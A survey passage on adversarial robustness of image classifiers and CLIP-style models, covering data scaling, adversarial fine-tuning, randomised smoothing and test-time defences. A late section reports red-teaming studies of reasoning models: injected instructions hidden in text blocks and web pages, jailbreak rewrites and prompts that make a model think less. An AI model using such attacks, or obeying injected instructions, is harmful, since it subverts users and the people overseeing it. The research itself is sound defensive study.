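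Extra training images improved robustness almost as much without labels as with them. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabelled photographs raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using their true labels raised it only to 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement obtained from the same number of labelled ones.

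On CIFAR-10, the benefit of adding images diminished quickly. Adding 100,000 images gave roughly half the gain of adding 500,000, though Carmon and colleagues warn that they had trouble tuning the training for each amount. Altering the existing images more heavily, for example by blanking out patches, gave essentially no improvement.

### Generated images and a ceiling near 90%

Researchers later replaced scraped photographs with images from generative models, and by 2023 they had adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on up to 50 million of them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used up to 300 million distinct generated images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with a previous record of 71.07%, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

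They also trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The middle term is the part of the loss that comes from having too few images. A, B, E and the exponents are fitted constants, and B and E are smaller when the generated images are closer to real ones. More data therefore makes an adversarially trained model more robust, but can't remove the part of the loss that depends on the model's size or the part that always remains.

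By this formula, the previous record-holders had used too many parameters and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and gained about 1 point. This result supports the robust-training version fairly directly.

However, the generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so the new pictures came indirectly from the same photographs. Adversarial training evidently hadn't extracted all the useful information from those photographs, and the generated images helped partly by providing another way to use the existing data.

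According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. To find out why it might stop there, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

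They judged 727 of the perturbed images invalid, meaning the images no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the network and most human participants chose the same wrong class. Such an image isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a person wouldn't choose the original class either. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

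The human average may match the ceiling partly by luck, since there were only three participants, all from the research team. The match still suggests that a radius of 8/255 is too large for some of these tiny pictures, and that part of the remaining error therefore has nothing to do with data. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

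### Adversarial training on a billion web images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, moved from CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide images to full-size photographs and to web collections larger than CLIP's training set. Their method, AdvXL, saves computation by training mostly on shrunken images with weak attacks of one or two steps. A short final stage uses full-size images and three-step attacks. Since web images have captions instead of class labels, the network learns to match each perturbed image to the vector that a fixed, CLIP-like text encoder gives its caption.

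The table shows results on ImageNet at 4/255, under 20 steps of PGD. The third column counts repeats.

| Network | Largest training set | Images processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 0.29 billion | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
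| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M, 400 million | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Between the top and bottom rows of the table, robust accuracy rises by 15.2 points, but the dataset grows a thousandfold, the network is larger, it processes far more images, and the total computation is about 53 times as great. The only step that changes the data alone is training ViT-L/16 on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet for the same length of time. This used ten times as many different images and added 1.1 points. The table has only one figure per setting, so that gain could be partly chance.

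The 1.1 points may also understate the value of the larger dataset. Training for longer brought diminishing returns on ImageNet but added 2.2 points on ImageNet-21K. Larger networks also seemed to need more images. ViT-H/14 was no more robust than ViT-L/16 when both were trained on ImageNet (54.8% against 55.0%), but was 2.2 points ahead after longer training on ImageNet-21K. Extra data may therefore help mostly by making longer training and larger networks worthwhile.

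AdvXL's largest network, which has a billion parameters and was trained on DataComp-1B, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 4/255. The previous record was 59.6%, and the improvement required roughly 15 times as much computation.

### Making CLIP robust

Another approach uses less compute by starting from the released CLIP model and adversarially fine-tuning its image encoder. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, perturbs each ImageNet photograph to weaken its match with the sentence describing its correct class, then trains the encoder to restore the match.

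FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. If φ is the encoder during fine-tuning and φ₀ is the original one, FARE minimises the average of

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over all perturbations δ within the radius.

During training, the vector for a perturbed picture has to stay close to the one the original CLIP produced for the unaltered picture. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

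In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style image encoder adversarially from the start of pretraining. They compared the result, ΔCLIP, with the original CLIP and with versions fine-tuned with TeCoA and FARE at 4/255. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under two of the attacks in AutoAttack.

| Model | Images used for adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
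|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 76.6% | 0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 1.28 million | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 1.28 million | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | about 1.3 billion | 74.8% | 60.0% |

Ordinary training on 400 million captioned images gave CLIP no measurable robustness at this radius. Brief adversarial fine-tuning on about 0.3% as many images then raised its robustness by 35 to 43 points. A shortage of ordinary images seems unlikely to explain the initial lack of robustness, since fine-tuning barely increased the number of images CLIP had learned from.

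ΔCLIP's further lead is much harder to attribute to data. Its network is larger, a language model wrote half of its captions, and its loss includes an extra term for generating captions. The last stage of its training also used a radius of 8/255, twice that of the test. The training radius can make a large difference, since a version of CLIP fine-tuned with FARE at 2/255 scored only 17.4% at 4/255. Network size probably matters too. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that larger networks were more robust, as well as more accurate on clean images, after adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet.

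On other datasets, the gaps between these models were often wider. At 4/255, robust accuracy on Stanford Cars was 8.5% for TeCoA, 12.7% for FARE and 88.0% for ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models overfitted to ImageNet, whose images are much less varied than the web's. But web data didn't help everywhere. On the satellite images of EuroSAT, ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was 5.0%, and its clean accuracy was 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP.

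### Web images against ImageNet

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares web images with ImageNet more closely, starting every run from the same small CLIP model. Some runs adversarially fine-tuned the model on a million randomly chosen web images with captions, using CLIP's original kind of loss, and others fine-tuned it on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. Across 14 other datasets, average robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 34.9% with web images and 32.2% with TeCoA on ImageNet. Adding two loss terms that keep the encoder's outputs stable for perturbed images raised the web figure to 37.7%. ImageNet training did better on ImageNet itself, where the best ImageNet-trained method tested led by about 8 points under PGD.

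These runs differ in their loss as well as their images, so Xing and colleagues tried two intermediate versions. On ImageNet with plain class names, CLIP's loss did no better than TeCoA's. Captioning each ImageNet photograph with a vision-language model worked better than existing methods, but not as well as using web images. Detailed text and varied images therefore both seem to help.

Xing and colleagues also varied the number of web images. Increasing it from 100,000 to a million raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.8% to 37.7% and clean accuracy from 53.7% to 55.8%. Because the starting model, loss and source of the images stayed the same, this is one of the better tests of the robust-training version on a model with web-scale pretraining. The smaller gain in clean accuracy is less informative than it seems, though, because CLIP already had a clean accuracy of 62.0% before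 fine-tuning, and more data could only reduce the loss.

Better text descriptions can improve robustness without new photographs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that perturbations designed to lower an image's match with one sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", often failed to lower its match with more detailed descriptions. Perturbing images against several descriptions at once made the training attacks more effective, and average robust accuracy on 15 other datasets was at least 3.85 points higher than with earlier methods.

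### Ordinary pretraining as a starting point

Ordinary pretraining can still make adversarial training work better. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained normally on ImageNet. Pretraining raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average.

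Without pretraining, a transformer reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its training images. It underfitted, unlike the convolutional network of Schmidt and colleagues, which overfitted. Pretraining seems to have helped by giving the optimisation a better starting point, not by narrowing a gap between training and test accuracy.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave slightly less robustness than pretraining on ImageNet-1K, even though ImageNet-21K has over ten times as many images. This suggests that the amount of ordinary data is not what matters. Mo and colleagues found a similar pattern on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Both tasks are small, so more pretraining might still help on a harder one.

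Ordinary web pretraining also isn't necessary for robustness on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues compare AdvXL with earlier models, including a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. That model scored 53.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while CLIP with TeCoA scored 42.5%, despite having a larger network and pretraining on 400 million other images. The ViT-B/16 had far more adversarial training, about 300 passes through ImageNet.

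### Whether adversarial examples are data

Researchers often describe adversarial training as adding adversarial examples to the training data. If that description is right, CLIP is fragile because its training data lacked adversarial examples, and a modified version of the data-scarcity explanation still holds.

The training program computes each adversarial example from a photograph already in the training set and the model's current weights, and usually discards it after one update. Adversarial training therefore adds no new observations of the world and changes only the loss.

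The new loss adds information that the photographs lack, which is the assumption that no change within the radius alters the right answer. Carmon and colleagues make the related argument that keeping predictions stable around an input shouldn't inherently require labels. FARE is an extreme case because its only targets are the outputs of the original, fragile CLIP.

The distinction between data and objective isn't perfectly sharp. Many researchers count mirrored copies of a photograph as extra data, but using them, like adversarial training, assumes that certain changes to an image leave the correct answer the same. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary training on a fixed set of filtered images can produce a fairly robust network, though they needed an adversarially trained network to make those images. When Howe and colleagues trained language models adversarially, they stored the attacked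 texts in a pool and reused them, much like ordinary examples.

Still, counting adversarial examples as data makes the data-scarcity account almost impossible to test, because any fragile model would then lack data by definition, however many photographs it had learned from. If "data" means photographs and their labels or captions, the account makes a testable prediction, which failed for two networks that Carmon and colleagues trained on the same 550,000 images. Changing the training objective raised robust accuracy from zero to 62.5%.

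A change within the radius can alter the answer a person would give, contrary to the assumption behind the new objective. It did so in the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce such images, in which case adversarial training sometimes teaches the network a wrong label.

### Costs and other attacks

Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of ordinary training. Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still consider adversarial training from scratch impractical for large vision-language models because it needs so much computation and data. They fine-tune CLIP's encoder instead, using image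 captions in place of class names.

Most of these methods also reduce clean accuracy. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA an encoder fine-tuned with FARE at 4/255, its accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. In a similar test, LLaVA lost less than a point with ΔCLIP as its encoder. Large-scale adversarial pretraining may therefore avoid much of the loss, though ΔCLIP's larger network probably helps too.

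Robustness carries over to some attacks that weren't used in training. AdvXL's largest model was trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. Under AutoAttack, it scored 70.4% against ℓ2 perturbations with a radius of 2, compared with a previous best of 56.2% for models trained the same way, and 46.7% against ℓ1 perturbations with a radius of 75, compared with 33.8%.

Protection against larger perturbations is weaker. The small CLIP that Xing and colleagues fine-tuned on web images at 1/255 was only about 4% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255. They also tested TGA-ZSR, an earlier fine-tuning method that uses text to guide the encoder's attention. It appeared to be among the most robust under PGD at 1/255, with 37.9% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 0.07% under AutoAttack at the same radius.

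Wang and colleagues also repeated Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attack on several versions of LLaVA, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The attack always succeeded when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder, but only 3.3% of the time when LLaVA used ΔCLIP and had itself been adversarially trained. At that perturbation size, some of the altered images appeared to show parts of the attacker's message as text.

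## Experiments that seek robustness without adversarial training

A classifier can have guaranteed robustness without ever training on an adversarial example, though the networks that Carmon and colleagues trained on the same 550,000 images might suggest that robustness requires simulated attacks. In 2022, researchers achieved this with a published classifier and a published image generator, without changing the weights of either. Several other methods also leave the model unchanged and use extra computation on each input, but most have weaker evidence.

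### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common prediction.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation g is certain to withstand. Let p_A be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

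R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change g's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) about −2.33, so R is about 1.16. If the vote is split 60 to 40 instead, R is only 0.13.

With two classes, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change.
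2. Among all classifiers that are right on a share p_A of the old cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.
3. That worst classifier is still right on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new cloud.
4. This share is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the formula for R with p_B = 1 − p_A.

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 could reduce the right answer's share of the vote from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority.

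The theorem holds for any f and covers every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented yet. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% sure only that p_A is above about 0.9993, which caps R at about 3.2σ. A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

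Ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so researchers usually train the base classifier on images with random noise added. This differs from ordinary training, but it is not adversarial training because no attacker chooses the noise.

### Borrowing a denoiser

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) avoided retraining the classifier by first passing each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network that removes the noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images and are trained to predict original pictures from versions with random noise added. Carlini and colleagues matched the smoothing noise to a level used in the model's training, ran the model for a single step and passed the cleaned picture to BEiT, a published classifier. The usual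 procedure of many small steps produced sharper pictures but sometimes added false details that caused the classifier to make mistakes.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images that a method is guaranteed to classify correctly under any perturbation no larger than the listed radius. The last column gives the clean accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' method at the noise level used for each radius.

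| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Clean accuracy, Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

These radii are small by the standards of the ℓ∞ attacks on CLIP. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each colour value by only about a third of 1/255. To cover every perturbation of up to 1/255, R must be about 1.52. At a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy was 38.1%, whereas undefended CLIP is almost always wrong under attack at 1/255. Covering 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1, far larger than any in the table. Adversarial training therefore remains well ahead at 4/255, although its accuracy was measured under attack, not proved.

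The method also reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computation. BEiT alone has a clean accuracy of 88.6%, and even the lowest noise level reduces it by about 6 points. Each certificate requires 10,000 noisy copies of the image, and Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 chip, in batches of 32. If that figure applies to each copy, a certificate takes about four hours. If it applies to a whole batch, a certificate takes about eight minutes. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies.

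Their experiments on CIFAR-10 help separate the effect of denoising from that of extra data. With a diffusion model and a classifier both trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%. Switching to a larger classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K raised it to 63.0%. Fine-tuning the original classifier on denoised CIFAR-10 images instead raised it to 63.8%, without any outside data.

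The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 0.0% at the same radius. Training on the same small collection of photographs can therefore yield a guaranteed accuracy of more than 60%, without adversarial examples at any stage. This is strong evidence that robustness does not require adversarial training data. It also suggests that a shortage of photographs does not explain the 0.0%.

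### Cleaning up the input

A diffusion model that accepts a class name as input can also act as a classifier. A program adds noise to copies of a picture, has the model predict the noise in each copy once for every class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error. Researchers hope that a model that has to account for the whole picture will depend less on the faint patterns that happen to separate two classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each noisy copy requires 1,000 predictions. An attacker who uses gradients has to compute them through all of these predictions, so testing the classifier thoroughly also takes a lot of compute.

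*Navigating the Trade-off* (Xu and Sun, 2025) reviews CLIPure, a method that cleans up CLIP's vector for a picture instead of the picture. One version uses a diffusion model from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to estimate how likely the vector is to come from an unaltered picture, then adjusts the vector to increase that likelihood. The argument for cleaning up the vector is that it has far fewer dimensions than the picture, which leaves less room for error.

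Xing and colleagues defend CLIP by perturbing the picture again. They found that a little random noise moved an attacked picture's vector less than it normally moves an unaltered picture's vector. If the noise barely moves a picture's vector, their program treats the picture as possibly attacked and takes a few PGD steps to push the vector as far as possible from where the attacker left it, changing no colour value by more than 4/255. This counterattack needs no labels or training.

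Across 16 datasets, the counterattack raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 20.6%. That setting used more counterattack steps, and clean accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 59.7% to 34.0%.

The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but did not know about the defence, so the 39.2% does not estimate accuracy against an attacker who knows about it. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for a test-time defence can get around it. They describe such an attack on their own defence, in which the function the attacker maximises includes the counterattack.

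Belousov and colleagues protect DINOv2 by dithering its input images. They round each colour value to one of a few levels, such as three, spread the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, and then blur the result. Under PGD at 3/255, this raised the small DINOv2's accuracy on everyday photographs from 0.0% to 89.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. Blurring alone gave 88.6% under PGD. Dithering helped more against the attack that averages gradients over transformed copies, where accuracy was 79.6% with dithering and blur and 69.7% with blur alone.

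Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker computes gradients as if the rounding step weren't there. Accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%, which they take as confirmation that the defence is robust. But the attack was probably weak. It accounts for the dithering but not the blur, even though a blur's gradient is easy to compute. It also failed against the undefended model when it dithered the image at every step, leaving accuracy at 91.6%, compared with 0.4% without the dithering. Its failure against the defended model is therefore little evidence of robustness.

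For comparison, Belousov and colleagues used a diffusion model to denoise DINOv2's inputs, much as Carlini and colleagues did for BEiT. Accuracy barely fell, from 80.6% on clean images to about 79% under each of the three attacks, but clean accuracy was 14 points lower than without a defence.

Randomised smoothing is the only defence described so far that comes with a proof that an informed attacker will fail within the stated radius. The counterattack and dithering results may partly hold up, but both defences could have the same flaw as most of those in the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients.

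### Longer reasoning

Language models can use extra computation by reasoning for longer before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested at OpenAI whether this made two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust to attacks. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect.

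In one group of tests, the model received an arithmetic problem, a marked block of text, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model give a chosen answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. One attack filled the block with many worked examples that all gave the attacker's answer. For any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Malicious instructions hidden in a web page also stopped working in most settings when the model reasoned for longer.

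Longer reasoning also made it harder for people to find jailbreaks. Forty testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level, about 16 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

Other attacks were less affected:

- An attacking language model that could rewrite harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. It often removed the harmful intent, for example by turning a request into a general question about online privacy. Zaremba and colleagues blame unclear rules for this, since the model's policy may well allow an answer to the rewritten question.
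- A white-box attacker who could insert arbitrary vectors in place of tokens still succeeded if allowed enough of them, although reasoning helped.
- A prompt that persuaded o1-mini to think less made it easier to attack. Unusually long reasoning was no protection either, because the model was sometimes stuck in an unproductive loop, and attacks then succeeded more often than usual.
- Perturbed images still fooled a version of o1 that accepts pictures. The attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

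These experiments suggest that more computation at the time of use improves robustness, which more pretraining has not done. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, in which models with more pretraining computation were, if anything, less robust on jailbreak benchmarks. Both models in the experiments had already been through OpenAI's safety training, so the results don't show how robust a model can be without any adversarial data.

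Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. They also point out that longer reasoning is a risk if attackers can read it, because each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful or secret. If every token has at least a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one of L tokens does is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. When they measured robustness to injected instructions on the reasoning instead of the final answer, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer.

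### Reasoning about perturbed images

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, investigated why reasoning had helped so little with images. They argue that reasoning helps a model resist an attack only if the model still perceives the input well enough to follow instructions about it. They gave vision-language models 200 pictures perturbed at 16/255 to fool other models, and asked them to answer with and without step-by-step reasoning.

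| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with a FARE encoder | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP, adversarially trained throughout | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 13.0% | 18.0% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 classes and the others from 30, so the two groups' accuracies aren't comparable. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that the gains were statistically significant only for the two models with adversarial training. This emphasis overstates the contrast, because ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points and the version with FARE gained 9.5, a difference of six pictures.

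A white-box test gives clearer support. The attacker tried to make a model give a false one-word answer, such as "cube" for the shape of a football. McDonald and colleagues added a correct description to the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated it up to five times. With a perturbation limit of 64/255, including the description five times rather than omitting it raised the number of attack steps needed from about 6 to 7 on ordinary LLaVA and from 25 to 63 on the most robust model. Repeating a sentence is a crude substitute for reasoning, but the result suggests extra computation on images mostly adds to robustness a model already has.

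### Human vision

People are hard to fool with tiny changes to an image, although they have had no known adversarial training. They also learn from far fewer captioned pictures than CLIP did. But they watch a moving, three-dimensional world for years and can touch what they see, and nobody knows how many still images that experience is equivalent to.

People aren't completely immune either. In a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, perturbations computed for neural networks made people choose the wrong class somewhat more often when they saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second. When people have unlimited time, such perturbations usually have a slight effect.

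The comparison overstates human robustness by an unknown amount, because researchers can't compute gradients through a human brain. Every attack on people is therefore a black-box attack, and black-box attacks can be far weaker than white-box ones, as they were against the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained. Human vision shows that a system can be much more robust than CLIP without any known adversarial training, but nobody knows how well people would withstand the attacks that researchers use on CLIP.

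A person normally judges a scene from many slightly different versions of it, because the eyes move several times a second and neurons respond with some random variation. This loosely resembles randomised smoothing, though nobody has shown that it explains human robustness.

The proof for randomised smoothing shows that robustness does not strictly require simulated attackers. But every success with artificial models has added something to ordinary training and a single prediction, such as noise, a denoiser, a vote or a long chain of reasoning. Smoothing, like adversarial training, assumes that a small change to a picture leaves the right answer unchanged, but it builds this assumption into how the classifier predicts instead of into the loss.
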